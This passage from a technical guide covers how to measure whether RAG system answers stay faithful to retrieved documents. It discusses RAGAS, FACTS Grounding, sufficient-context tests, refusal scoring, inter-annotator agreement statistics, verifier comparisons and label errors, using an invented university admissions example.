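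If the search step retrieved only D1 to D3, the admissions example has a claim recall of 4/4 and a context precision of 3/3. Context utilization is 2/4 and faithfulness is 2/5, so the fault is in the writing. If the search had missed D3, claim recall would have fallen to 2/4, and no change to the writing prompt could have supplied the missing facts from the documents. RAGAS also includes claim recall, as "context recall", and *RESIN* (2026), which presents a search method, uses it for this purpose.

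Where no reference answer exists, RAGAS offers a substitute called answer relevance. An LLM reads the answer and writes *n* questions that it could be answering. The software then compares each one, *q*ᵢ, with the real question, *q*, using numerical representations of their meaning:

answer relevance = (1 ÷ *n*) × Σ sim(*q*, *q*ᵢ)

Es and colleagues intend this measure to penalise incomplete answers and padding. It is only a rough indication, because it doesn't show which fact is missing. It also doesn't depend on whether the answer is right: "The fee is £75" and "The fee is £60" would probably both lead the LLM to write a question about the fee.

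### FACTS Grounding: one verdict for each answer

FACTS Grounding, the benchmark by Jacovi and colleagues, applies the all-or-nothing rule without splitting the answer. Each of its 1,719 prompts (860 public and 859 private) contains a document from the web, a request about it, and an instruction to use only that document. The documents average 2,500 tokens, with a maximum of 32,000, and cover fields such as finance, medicine and law. People wrote the requests, which ask for summaries, rewritten documents and answers to questions. Their guidelines excluded tasks that need expert knowledge, mathematics or complex reasoning, so a high score is weak evidence that a model can apply admissions rules to an applicant's circumstances.

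The scoring has three steps:

1. Several LLM judges each read the document, the request and the whole response. A judge marks the response accurate only if every claim that needs support has it.
2. Each judge's score is the percentage of responses it marks accurate, and the benchmark averages these scores.
3. The judges also decide whether the response addresses the request. A response that doesn't is disqualified, and counts as inaccurate however well the document supports it.

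Judging each response whole avoids the multiplication of errors described above, at the price of overlooking small faults in long answers.

The benchmark uses more than one judge because models tend to rate their own answers higher. In the original version, which used Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judges rated their own outputs 3.23% higher on average. Averaging the judges' scores reduces this bias, but the result still depends on how strict the judges are. On the public prompts, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 69.2% when judged by Gemini 1.5 Pro and 50.1% when judged by GPT-4o. The second version's scores are not comparable with the earlier ones because it uses two new judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Their agreement with human labels is moderate.

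Disqualification is necessary because a vague response, like the earlier one about wind energy, can be fully supported and still give the reader almost no information. Without this step, training a model to raise its score could teach it to write vague responses.

In the original version, disqualification lowered the nine models' average scores by 0.4 to 2.9 percentage points. Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 85.8% to 82.9% and lost first place to Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental, although the gap between them was within the margin of error both before and after. The effect was small partly because a response was disqualified only if all three judges agreed. This rule removes only the worst responses, so a response that answers half of the request may well stay in and score the same as a complete one.

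Another benchmark in the same suite, in which models answer questions about images, measures completeness more directly. People list the essential facts for each question, and Cheng and colleagues report how often responses cover those facts and how often they are free of contradictions. Gemini 3 Pro scored 68.4% for coverage and 57.3% for avoiding contradictions, while GPT-5 scored 59.9% and 64.7%. The combined accuracy, which requires both, was 46.1% for Gemini 3 Pro and 44.1% for GPT-5. These combined figures don't show that GPT-5 omits more and Gemini 3 Pro makes more false statements.

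In the December 2025 results for FACTS Grounding, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%). The margins of error were about two points, so the last three were tied. Gemini 3 Pro still led the whole suite, whose headline score averages four benchmarks. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro when answering with web search and 35% fewer when answering from memory. But it scored five points lower on keeping to a supplied document, so a team that needed faithful answers would have picked the wrong one of the two if it had relied on the headline score.

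By 25 March 2026, GPT-5.2 ranked first with 76.17%, according to the newsletter The Aggregate Digest. Developers have released several newer models since then, so neither ranking shows which model keeps to documents best today.

### When the passages don't contain the answer

Every prompt in FACTS Grounding comes with a document that can answer it. In practice, the search step often returns passages that can't, and the right response is then to decline. To score these cases, an evaluator has to judge whether the passages can answer the prompt, as well as judging the response.

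*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a test for whether the retrieved passages are enough to answer a question. They are sufficient if and only if the question has a plausible answer given the information in them. The test requires neither a reference answer nor the system's reply. D3 is sufficient for "What is the application fee?" even if the university has since raised the fee, because D3 still yields a plausible answer. Nothing in D1 to D3 is sufficient for "How long do decisions take?"

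Text is sufficient for a question if it supports some answer, whereas support is judged for a particular answer. Relevant text can still be insufficient. If the question is which country Ali lives in, text that only places him in Paris is insufficient, because he could be in Paris, France or Paris, Texas. Adding that he took a train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend makes the text sufficient. Text is also insufficient if it is inconclusive or contradictory, or if it contains only part of what the question requires.

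An LLM can apply the test fairly well. On 115 difficult, human-labelled examples, Gemini 1.5 Pro was right 93% of the time when its prompt included one worked example, compared with 83% for an entailment model that was also given the reference answer. With only 115 test examples, Gemini 1.5 Pro's true accuracy could be several points higher or lower.

Joren and colleagues used these labels to analyse answers to about 1,450 questions from three datasets. Supplying retrieved text made the models decline less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without it and 52% with it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%. Some of this drop is welcome, since the text made more questions answerable, but the models also gave many wrong answers when the text was insufficient. Models showed the same weakness on *GaRAGe*, the benchmark by Sorodoc and colleagues, where even the best model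 declined at most 31% of the time when none of the passages was relevant.

Models answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time even when the context was insufficient. Joren and colleagues think this is mostly because the models had learned the answers in training. Other correct answers came from guessing on yes/no questions, or from filling a gap in the passages with outside knowledge. The researchers advise against declining whenever the context is insufficient, since that would lose many correct answers.

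That argument doesn't apply to a system that must answer only from a fixed set of documents. A correct answer from memory is still unsupported, and the organisation wants the system to withhold it. It is sensible for such a system to decline when the documents don't contain enough information, provided it applies this rule to each part of a question separately.

Where answers from memory are acceptable, Joren and colleagues propose combining the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate that its answer is correct. A simple statistical model uses both to predict the risk of error, and the system declines to answer when that risk exceeds a chosen level. In many settings, this raised the share of correct answers among those given, by 2% to 10% compared with using the model's confidence alone. It made no difference for Gemma 27B on the hardest dataset, where that model got only 18.4% right.

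### How much a refusal should cost

A single score for correct answers, wrong answers and refusals has to set a price for refusing. Plain accuracy treats a refusal as an error, so a model loses nothing by guessing. *PrismRAG* (2025), which trains models to ignore distracting passages, uses

factuality score = share of correct answers − share of hallucinated answers

A correct answer earns 1, a refusal 0 and a hallucinated answer −1. More generally, let *k* be the penalty for a wrong answer and *p* the probability that the answer is right. Answering is worth *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average, which is greater than the 0 for refusing only when

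*p* > *k* ÷ (1 + *k*)

With *k* = 1, as in *PrismRAG*, a wrong answer loses as much as a correct one gains, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. That threshold is far too low for a question about an admissions deadline. If an office considers an invented deadline nine times as bad as a correct one is good, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 90%.

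The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking. In the FACTS test of questions answered from memory, OpenAI's o3 was right 57.0% of the time and declined 1.9% of questions, while GPT-5 was right 55.7% of the time and declined 13.3%. o3 is ahead on accuracy, but GPT-5 leads by roughly 25 points to 16 if the score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

Scales with more levels don't necessarily solve the problem. *RMIT-ADM+S at the SIGIR 2025 LiveRAG Challenge* (2025), from a team in a competition for RAG systems, has an LLM judge score responses from −1 to 2. A correct answer with no irrelevant content gets 2, a useful answer with some irrelevant content gets 1, "I don't know" gets 0, and a response that doesn't answer the question gets −1. No level describes a response that answers two parts of a question correctly and declines the third, which may be the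 best response the documents support.

### When the passages cover part of the question

*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) tests this situation in a small pilot. Each question has three parts, and the supplied text covers one, two or all of them. In one scenario, a student asks whether an overseas degree qualifies, what English score is required, and whether a 70% average is enough. Five scenarios, each with six versions of the text, give 30 cases, with 50 covered and 40 uncovered parts in total.

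Many of the texts are written to lead the model into a false inference. One says that migrants pay a health surcharge and that family members have the same entitlement to care as the main visa holder, but doesn't say what the payment covers. The model could easily infer that healthcare is then free for the whole family, which the text doesn't support.

An LLM judge gives each part its own verdict:

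| | Answered from the text alone | Makes an unsupported claim | Makes no claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text covers the part | Correct answer | Answer plus claim | Unnecessary withholding |
| The text doesn't cover the part | Not possible | Unsupported claim | Correct withholding |

Refusals on safety or policy grounds get a separate verdict, because counting them as withholding would make a model that often refuses look careful. A hedged claim still counts as a claim, as in "I don't know, but it usually depends on your grades." Advice counts as a claim only if it states a fact.

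Mohammadi ran Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B five times on each case. In one condition, the prompt only described the text as reference material. The other condition added a sentence telling the model to answer only from the material and to say if the material didn't cover part of the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 was also the main judge, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 later judged the same responses.

| Rate | Judge | Claude Haiku 4.5, without → with instruction | Llama 3.1 8B, without → with instruction |
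|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims on uncovered parts | Haiku 4.5 | 0.71 → 0.00 | 0.90 → 0.06 |
| Unsupported claims on uncovered parts | Sonnet 5.5 | 0.85 → 0.02 | 0.93 → 0.09 |
| Claims added to covered parts | Haiku 4.5 | 0.25 → 0.02 | 0.26 → 0.08 |
| Claims added to covered parts | Sonnet 5.5 | 0.56 → 0.17 | 0.41 → 0.19 |
| Covered parts withheld | Haiku 4.5 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.01 → 0.07 |

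Without the instruction, both models filled most gaps from memory. Adding the one-sentence instruction nearly stopped this, according to both judges, so the high rates reflect the models' default behavior, not the limit of their ability. But the instruction also led the smaller model to withhold 7% of the parts it could have answered, which would not show up in a score that counts only unsupported claims.

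Most of the remaining errors were claims slightly stronger than the text. "Most programmes require 6.5" became "the score needed is 6.5", the same fault as claim 1 in the admissions answer. When the user asked whether job sites allowed bots, "Many job sites prohibit bots" became a plain "no". The main judge missed many of these errors. By the stricter judge's labels, both models still added a claim to more than one in six covered parts after the instruction. In a blind check of 30 parts from the runs with the instruction, Mohammadi's labels matched the main judge's on 20 and the stricter judge's on 22. Most disagreements were about added claims.

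Which model looked better also depended on the judge. Without the instruction, the share of parts the main judge marked correct was 10 percentage points higher for Claude Haiku 4.5 than for Llama 3.1 8B (95% interval 1 to 19). With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, the difference was −2 points (95% interval −11 to 8). Favouritism by the main judge towards its own answers could explain part of this change, but so could general leniency, and the experiment can't separate the two.

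Mohammadi also ran the RAGAS faithfulness score on 20 responses from two earlier rounds of hand labelling. All 20 scored below 1, including the five that Mohammadi had judged free of unsupported claims, and no other threshold separated those five from the rest. Counting any score below 1 as a fault rejects all 20 responses, so RAGAS agreed with the human labels on only the other 15. The low scores came from advice, arithmetic on supplied figures, and statements such as "I don't have that information", which the text doesn't contain.

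This is strong evidence that the metric can penalise correct withholding, since a single clean response with a low score is enough to show it. It is weak evidence of how common the problem is, because RAGAS ran with only one model, on 20 responses. The pilot as a whole has similar limits: one person wrote the cases and the rules and did all the labelling, only two models were tested, and both judges came from the same company. Claude Haiku 4.5 with the instruction also scored so close to perfect that comparing strong models would need harder cases.

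### Three numbers to report separately

In this invented example, an applicant asks about the fee, the English requirement and how long a decision takes. The search step retrieves D1 to D3, which cover the first two parts but not the third. The second column shows the share of claims supported when the software counts each "I can't find" statement as an unsupported claim, as RAGAS seems to have done in the pilot.

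| Answer | Share of claims supported | Unsupported claims | Needless withholding | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The fee is £60. Most programmes require IELTS 6.5. Decisions take about six weeks." | 0.67 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| "The fee is £60. Most programmes require IELTS 6.5. I can't find how long decisions take." | 0.67 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| "The fee is £60. I can't find the English requirement. I can't find how long decisions take." | 0.33 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
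| "The fee is £75. Most programmes require IELTS 6.5. I can't find how long decisions take." | 0.33 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| "I can't find any of this." | 0.00 | 0 of 0 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

The share of claims gives the best possible answer, in the second row, the same 0.67 as one with an invented waiting time. It gives 0.33 both to an answer that is too cautious and to one with the wrong fee. The last three columns tell all five answers apart:

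- Unsupported claims = unsupported claims ÷ all claims, leaving out statements that the system can't find something
- Needless withholding = covered parts on which the answer makes no claim ÷ all covered parts
- Coverage = covered parts that the answer gets right from the documents ÷ all covered parts

A part counts as covered if the retrieved passages contain enough to answer it. Needless withholding and coverage don't always add up to 1, because an answer can also get a covered part wrong, as in the fourth row. If an answer gets a part right but adds an invented claim, the part still counts towards coverage and the invented claim counts as unsupported. Adding up the counts over all answers before dividing avoids the 0 ÷ 0 in the last row.

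Mohammadi counts silence about a part of the question that the documents don't cover as correct withholding. For an admissions office, it seems better to record silence separately, since an applicant may not notice that part of the reply is missing, or may assume that no rule exists. A statement that the documents don't contain something is a claim about the collection and needs its own check.

These numbers measure the writing step. To evaluate the whole system, a team can recompute withholding and coverage, counting a point as "covered" if the collection as a whole is sufficient. If the collection contains D4, which gives the decision time, the second answer then has one needless withholding out of three. The difference between the two results is the effect of the search step's misses.

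A team that must use the three numbers to choose one system can set a limit on the rate of unsupported claims and pick the system with the highest coverage among those below it. The team then has to state what rate of unsupported claims it will tolerate, which a weighted average would leave implicit in its weights.

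## Comparing the metric with human labels

Rates of unsupported claims, withholding and coverage all depend on a verifier's verdicts. To estimate how often those verdicts are right, a team has people label a sample of claims and compares their labels with the verifier's. The comparison is hard to interpret because much of the agreement can be due to chance and the people are sometimes wrong too.

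### Building a labelled sample

The validation study by Rehman and colleagues is a good model for the labelling itself. The two annotators labelled statements from answers about an anatomy textbook, a policy brief and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. Both worked from the same written protocol, which told them to:

- label a statement supported if the retrieved passages support it in any wording, and unsupported otherwise;
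- use only the text on display, without web searches, AI tools or outside knowledge, and ignore whether the statement is true;
- rely on the most literal evidence in unclear cases, and note their reasons if they wished;
- avoid discussing their labels until both had finished.

Neither annotator could see the other's labels or the software's, which might have swayed them.

Labellers will probably find the ban on outside knowledge the hardest rule to follow. A labeller who works in the admissions office may accept the claim that decisions take about six weeks because they know it is true, even though no document contains it. One from another department is less likely to make this mistake but more likely to misread a technical rule. The protocol should also include the team's own borderline cases.

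Each sentence needs more than one labeller. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), annotators chose between four labels for each sentence: supported, contradicted, not mentioned and supplementary, which also counts as faithful. After two rounds of training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time. When two agreed, their label was right 89% of the time. Annotators must sometimes have confused "contradicted" with "not mentioned", so the error rate for a simple choice between supported and unsupported is probably lower. A third person can settle disagreements between two labellers, but the team should keep the original labels to measure how often the two disagreed.

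The sample also needs enough unsupported claims. Rehman and colleagues used only questions that the source document could answer, so the annotators judged nearly every statement supported. With so few unsupported statements, the true negative rate is very uncertain. If a verifier catches 8 of 10 unsupported claims, the 95% confidence interval for its true negative rate is 49% to 94%. If it catches 80 of 100, the interval is 71% to 87%. When 5% of claims are unsupported, a team would have to label about 2,000 random claims to find 100 unsupported ones.

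A team can find more unsupported claims by adding questions that the documents don't fully answer. It can also label a larger share of the claims that the verifier flags, but it then has to weight the results. Suppose a verifier flags 100 of 1,000 claims. People label all 100, plus a random 100 of the 900 it accepted, and find 60 unsupported claims in the first group and 5 in the second. Those 5 represent about 45 among all the accepted claims, so the verifier's true negative rate, the share of unsupported claims it flags, is about 60/105, or 57%. Without weighting, the rate would come out as 60/65, or 92%.

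### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is the share of items that two raters label the same way. It can be high even if neither rater has read the documents. Suppose two raters label 100 claims, and each marks 90% as supported at random. On average, they produce this table:

| | Rater B: supported | Rater B: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: supported | 81 | 9 | 90 |
| Rater A: unsupported | 9 | 1 | 10 |
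| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 81 + 1 claims, or 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. In the table, *p*ₑ is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82, so kappa is 0. If the raters had agreed on 87 supported and 7 unsupported claims, raw agreement would be 94% and kappa would be 0.12 ÷ 0.18, or 0.67.

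The results for the policy brief in the study by Rehman and colleagues were close to the random case. The software and the annotators gave the same label to 93.1% of the 175 statements on average, yet kappa was −0.010. The published figures imply that one annotator marked 7 statements as unsupported and the other marked 15, including the same 7. The software flagged only one statement, which neither annotator had marked, so its true negative rate was zero by either annotator's labels.

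Rehman and colleagues nevertheless call the agreement very strong, because another coefficient, Gwet's AC1, was 0.926. AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement as 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of items that the raters label supported. This estimate shrinks as one label becomes dominant. For the two random raters above, it is 0.18, so their AC1 is (0.82 − 0.18) ÷ (1 − 0.18), or 0.78. A high AC1 therefore doesn't show that a verifier can find unsupported claims.

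When unsupported claims are rare, a few labels can change kappa a lot. The true positive and true negative rates, reported with the number of claims behind each, are easier to interpret than either coefficient. Kappa is still useful for comparing the two human labellers, since neither set of labels is the reference. On the policy brief, the labellers' kappa was 0.615. One was evidently stricter than the other, and the team could have discussed and settled this difference before labelling more.

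### When nearly every answer gets top marks

A similar problem affects ratings on a scale. In *The Coverage Illusion*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) studied a system that answers questions from the Danish National Encyclopedia, which has about 240,000 articles. Three people rated the faithfulness of 100 answers from 1 to 5. Their ratings averaged 4.78, and an LLM judge's averaged 4.82.

Agreement between the three people was close to nil. Krippendorff's alpha, which works for any number of raters and for scales as well as labels, was 0.01. It is defined as

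α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Hussain and Nielbo attribute the low alpha to a ceiling effect. Nearly all ratings are at the top of the scale, which leaves very little variation for annotators to agree on. They add that even perfectly consistent annotators would get an alpha near zero if almost every item received the same rating.

A high average rating doesn't by itself make alpha low. If all three people gave 4 to the same 22 answers and 5 to the other 78, the average would be 4.78 and alpha would be 1. If each person instead gave 4 to 22 answers chosen at random, the average would be the same but alpha would be about 0. When most ratings are at the maximum, a few ratings can change alpha a lot, but a value of 0.01 still means that people mostly marked down different answers.

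The study is reasonable evidence that people found few serious faults in these answers, but hardly any answers were clearly unfaithful, so it is poor evidence that either the people or the judge could recognise one that was. The judge's scores did correlate with the average human rating (a Spearman rank correlation of 0.59), so the ratings can't be pure noise. This correlation is hard to reconcile with an alpha of 0.01 without seeing the individual ratings. Alpha was 0.50 for the relevance of the answers, where ratings averaged 4.18 and varied more.

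Agreement is more informative when the answers vary in quality. Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, had two experts score 50 answers from 0 (no claim supported) to 1 (every claim supported). The experts' averages were 0.75 and 0.70, with standard deviations of about 0.25, and their scores correlated at 0.96. RAGAS scores, with GPT-5.1 as the judge, correlated with the two experts' scores at 0.83 and 0.77.

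How well the metric agrees with human labels depends on how fine a distinction it has to make. When Levy and colleagues reduced each score to above or below 0.5, the kappa between RAGAS and one of the experts was 0.92. But the RAGAS score was within 0.1 of that expert's on only 54% of answers, while the two experts were within 0.1 of each other on 80%. With a cutoff of 0.5, an answer with one invented claim in ten is counted the same as a perfect one, so the kappa of 0.92 is no evidence that RAGAS would detect the invented refund.

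Levy and colleagues also warn that 50 answers are too few to confirm their rankings of RAG systems. They compared 122 configurations, so the sample has fewer than one answer for every two. A team that wants to use a metric to choose between systems needs labelled answers from each one.

### Agreement figures from preference tests

Vendors and papers often justify using an LLM judge by citing its results on general benchmarks for judges. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), the largest recent comparison, tested 21 judges. On MT-Bench, where a judge decides which of two chatbot replies is better, kappa was 34 to 41 percentage points below raw agreement for every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.51, with a raw agreement of 84.9%.

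Correcting for chance explains only part of this gap. With two equally common options, raw agreement of 84.9% would give a kappa of 0.70. The raw figure leaves out pairs that people rated as ties, while kappa seems to include them, so much of the difference may come from ties. On RewardBench, which has no ties, the average gap was about 10 points.

The study concerns which reply people prefer, not whether documents support a claim, so its figures don't apply to faithfulness. But it does show that a judge's rank can change greatly between two benchmarks for the same kind of comparison. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, which tests whether the judge picks the objectively correct reply. Neither rank is therefore a good reason to trust the judge with admissions rules.

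### Verifiers with similar accuracy that flag different claims

Even benchmarks for support can make two verifiers look interchangeable when they are not. Godbole and Jia compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-3.5-turbo and three trained MiniCheck models on the 11 datasets of LLM-AggreFact. They split one dataset, RAGTruth, into its four parts, for a total of 14 subsets.

The two best verifiers, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B and GPT-4-turbo, had average balanced accuracies of 77.4% and 76.2%. Godbole and Jia measured their overlap by dividing the number of claims that both flagged by the number that at least one flagged. For example, if each verifier flags 100 claims and 60 are the same, the overlap is 60/140, or 43%. The overlap was below 50% on 5 of the 14 subsets and below 65% on 9. It was lower where unsupported claims were rare, as they are in most working systems. A team that reads the flagged claims to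 find its system's errors could therefore fix different problems depending on the verifier it chose.

The two kinds of error also distort the overall error rate. On one set of dialogue summaries, GPT-4-turbo and MiniCheck-RoBERTa had balanced accuracies of 68.5% and 68.8%. Their estimates for one of the systems that wrote the summaries were very different:

| | Human labels | GPT-4-turbo | MiniCheck-RoBERTa |
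|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported sentences | 19.2% | 6.3% | 31.4% |
| Summaries with at least one unsupported sentence | 49.0% | 19.2% | 78.8% |

Human annotators labeled about half of the summaries as free of unsupported claims, compared with four in five for GPT-4-turbo and one in five for MiniCheck-RoBERTa.

#### Comparing systems

Teams often care less about the exact error rate than about which of two systems is better. On the eight subsets with answers from at least six systems, Godbole and Jia tested whether the error rates of each pair of systems differed significantly, once with the human labels and once with the verifier's. They counted the verifier as wrong on a pair if only one of the two tests found a significant difference. GPT-4-turbo was wrong on 26% of pairs on average, and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on 20%.

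The errors behind these figures were false alarms, where a verifier reported a significant difference that the human labels didn't show, and missed differences. No verifier found a system significantly better when the human labels showed it was significantly worse, so the figures are not the chance of picking the worse system. On the dialogue summaries, the human labels showed no significant difference in any of 15 pairs of systems, but GPT-4-turbo reported five. On a set of meeting summaries, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B missed all five significant differences in the human labels. Each system had few labelled answers, so the human labels may also have missed some real differences.

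#### Wording and distance

Godbole and Jia then looked at which claims the verifiers got wrong. They measured the overlap in wording as the share of a claim's pairs of adjacent words that also appear in the document. All five verifiers tended to reject supported claims with little overlap. They also accepted many unsupported claims that took most of their wording from the document. "You need 6.5 in IELTS" is this kind of claim. In summaries and long answers, the verifiers rejected only about half of such claims.

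Agreement with human labels can conceal this weakness, because a verifier may be able to recover many benchmark labels from surface form alone.

Splitting documents into pieces made Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B accept fewer claims overall. It mainly affected claims that draw on distant parts of a document. Godbole and Jia looked separately at claims where the whole document contained more of the claim's wording than any single piece did. For these claims, splitting changed the verdict from supported to unsupported more than 10% of the time on 8 of 11 datasets. The opposite change happened less than 5% of the time on every dataset.

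#### Tuning the threshold

A verifier that returns a score needs a threshold above which it accepts a claim, usually 0.5. Godbole and Jia suggest choosing this threshold with labelled data so that the share of claims the verifier flags matches the share that people found unsupported. They tested this with Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on the four parts of RAGTruth, tuning the threshold on answers from one system and applying it to the other five. The table gives the average difference between the estimated and labelled error rates, in percentage points.

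| Part of RAGTruth | Threshold of 0.5 | Tuned to match the error rate | Tuned for balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail news | 3.9 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Recent news | 3.0 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| MS MARCO web questions | 14.4 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Yelp business data | 15.4 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

Tuning for balanced accuracy made the estimates worse on every part. Balanced accuracy gives supported and unsupported claims equal weight, even when unsupported claims are rare. Suppose 10% of claims are unsupported and the verifier classifies 80% of each kind correctly. It will flag 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 26% of claims, and most of the flagged claims will be supported.

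Matching the error rate works by letting false alarms and misses cancel out. It improves the total without making the verdicts on individual claims more trustworthy, so it is little help to a reviewer who has to act on each flag. Each test also used only one kind of text, so a threshold tuned on one kind may not work on another.

#### Newer verifiers

The models in this study date from 2024 or earlier. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) ran the nearest retest in *Verifying the Verifiers*, sampling claims from the same 11 datasets and three others. They tested a 7B MiniCheck model and 12 LLMs, including OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Adding nine worked examples to the prompt improved all but one of the LLMs, and o1 with examples did best. The MiniCheck model was furthest behind on claims that require combining several facts, which fits the earlier finding about distant evidence.

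They did not repeat the tests of overlap, system ordering or wording, so there is little evidence on whether today's verifiers still have those faults. Strong models still disagree about faithfulness. Levy and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 the same scoring instructions for 220 answers, and the two judges' kappa was only 0.35. A team that changes its judge should expect its scores to change, and compare the new judge with human labels before drawing conclusions from the difference.

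### When the labels are wrong

When a verifier disagrees with a human label, the label is sometimes wrong. *TRUE* (2022) tested 12 metrics on 11 datasets with human labels. Among 80 items on which its best metrics contradicted the human label, 35 (44%) had annotation errors. That percentage doesn't apply to all labels, because the sample included only these disagreements.

Seo and colleagues searched for errors more systematically. They ran four LLMs on 1,749 claims, and for 40% of the claims, at least one model's verdict differed from the human label. Three LLM judges then checked the reasoning behind those verdicts. Human annotators reviewed the 344 claims that passed and found that 117 had the wrong label, 159 were ambiguous, and the LLM was wrong on the other 68. At least 16% of the original claims were therefore mislabelled or ambiguous.

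Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous claims changed the ranking. These are macro-F1 scores without worked examples in the prompt:

| Verifier | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0% (1st) | 86.0% (1st) |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4% (2nd) | 81.2% (5th) |
| o1 | 72.7% (3rd) | 85.4% (2nd) |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, reasoning version | 70.8% (4th) | 82.9% (3rd) |

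The procedure may favour LLMs, because Seo and colleagues looked for errors only where an LLM disagreed with the label, and the annotators read the LLM's reasoning before deciding. The ranking excludes the four LLMs used in the search, but other LLMs may well reason similarly. MiniCheck's fall is therefore stronger evidence of how easily a ranking can change than of MiniCheck's quality.

#### Errors in both directions

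The original annotators seem to have been too strict on the claims that Seo and colleagues examined. After the corrections and removals, the number of unsupported claims fell from 50 to 29 in ExpertQA and from 47 to 21 in the news summaries of AggreFact-CNN. Many of the errors that verifiers are supposed to find in ExpertQA may therefore not be errors, which may help explain why the leading verifiers have barely improved on it since 2024.

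When Yu and colleagues relabelled RAGTruth, they changed the labels on 1,546 answers and marked 3,540 stretches of unsupported text that the original labels had missed. About 39% of these were generalisations that went beyond the source, 25% were errors in numbers or logic, and 18% were inferences stated as fact. In one case, the source reported that 100 people had fallen ill, 95 passengers and 5 crew, but the answer read "100 passengers and 5 crew". A person checking a long answer could easily miss that error.

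Because errors occur in both directions, a team can't assume that a verifier's true accuracy is a fixed amount above or below its benchmark score.

#### Ambiguous claims and different rules

Annotators can disagree about an ambiguous claim however carefully they label it. The two annotators in the study by Seo and colleagues at first agreed on only 52.4% of the items they inspected. To see that one claim was supported, an annotator had to know that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United. Other claims rounded a figure from the document, such as 1,000.3 to 1,000. A written rule can decide such cases, but different benchmarks have different rules.

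The labelling rules matter most for claims that are true but absent from the source text, such as the six-week decision time. *RAGTruth* (2024) counts these claims as errors but gives them an extra tag so users can treat them differently. *FaithBench* (2024), a set of labelled summaries of news and other texts, labels them "benign", as *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) explains. A team using FaithBench to choose a verifier for a fixed document collection should count these claims as unsupported.

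Some labels weren't made to measure support. One dataset in *TRUE* records whether two sentences are paraphrases. A source supports a sentence that repeats only half of it, but the two are not paraphrases, although the dataset's construction makes such cases uncommon. *RAGBench* (2024) gets its labels from GPT-4-turbo, so a high score on it mainly shows agreement with an older model.

A verifier's accuracy on a benchmark also depends on how the benchmark's items were chosen. Verifiers reach only about 50% accuracy on *FaithBench*, which uses articles on which existing detectors often disagreed. *FaithBench* warns that the resulting rankings don't apply to ordinary summaries. Such a set is useful for studying hard cases, but it can't show how often a verifier will be wrong in an admissions office.

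#### Rechecking a team's own labels

A team's own labels will have the same problems, and checking every disagreement with the verifier is a sensible way to find them. But this can only raise the verifier's measured accuracy, because each correction turns a disagreement into an agreement, while wrong labels that the verifier agreed with stay in place. A team can avoid this by adding a random sample of claims on which the verifier and the labels agreed, then having someone relabel the whole batch without seeing either verdict. If that person overturns many of the agreements too, the labels aren't yet reliable enough to judge the verifier.

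## Testing whether the score changes when support changes

A verifier can agree with even a carefully checked label by relying on the claim's length and wording instead of comparing the claim with the document. A more direct test is to change one detail of an answer so that the documents no longer support it, keep everything else the same, and check whether the score falls.

### One edit to the admissions answer

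D1 reads "Most programmes require IELTS 6.5". If the admissions answer had begun "Most programmes require 6.5 in IELTS", three of its five claims would be supported, for a score of 0.60. Replacing that sentence with the original, "You need 6.5 in IELTS", leaves two supported claims, so the score should fall to 0.40.

If the system returns the same score both times, it has missed the edit. The verifier may have accepted the stronger claim, or the splitter may have dropped the word "most" from the first version, so the verifier checked the same claim twice. The list of extracted claims will show which happened. An all-or-nothing score would be 0 for both versions because of the invented refund, so testing that kind of score requires starting with an answer whose claims are all supported.

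The test also needs an edit that leaves support unchanged. "For most programmes, the required IELTS score is 6.5" means the same as the first version, so the support score should stay at 0.60. Without this check, a verifier that rejects any rewording would seem to pass.

A team can also edit the document. If D1 read "All programmes require IELTS 6.5", it would support "You need 6.5 in IELTS", and the score for the original answer should rise from 0.40 to 0.60. The claim is the same before and after the edit, so a verifier can't get both cases right by reading the claim alone.

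### Early tests on summaries

Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020), in *GO FIGURE*, set out five conditions for a metric that measures whether a source supports a summary:

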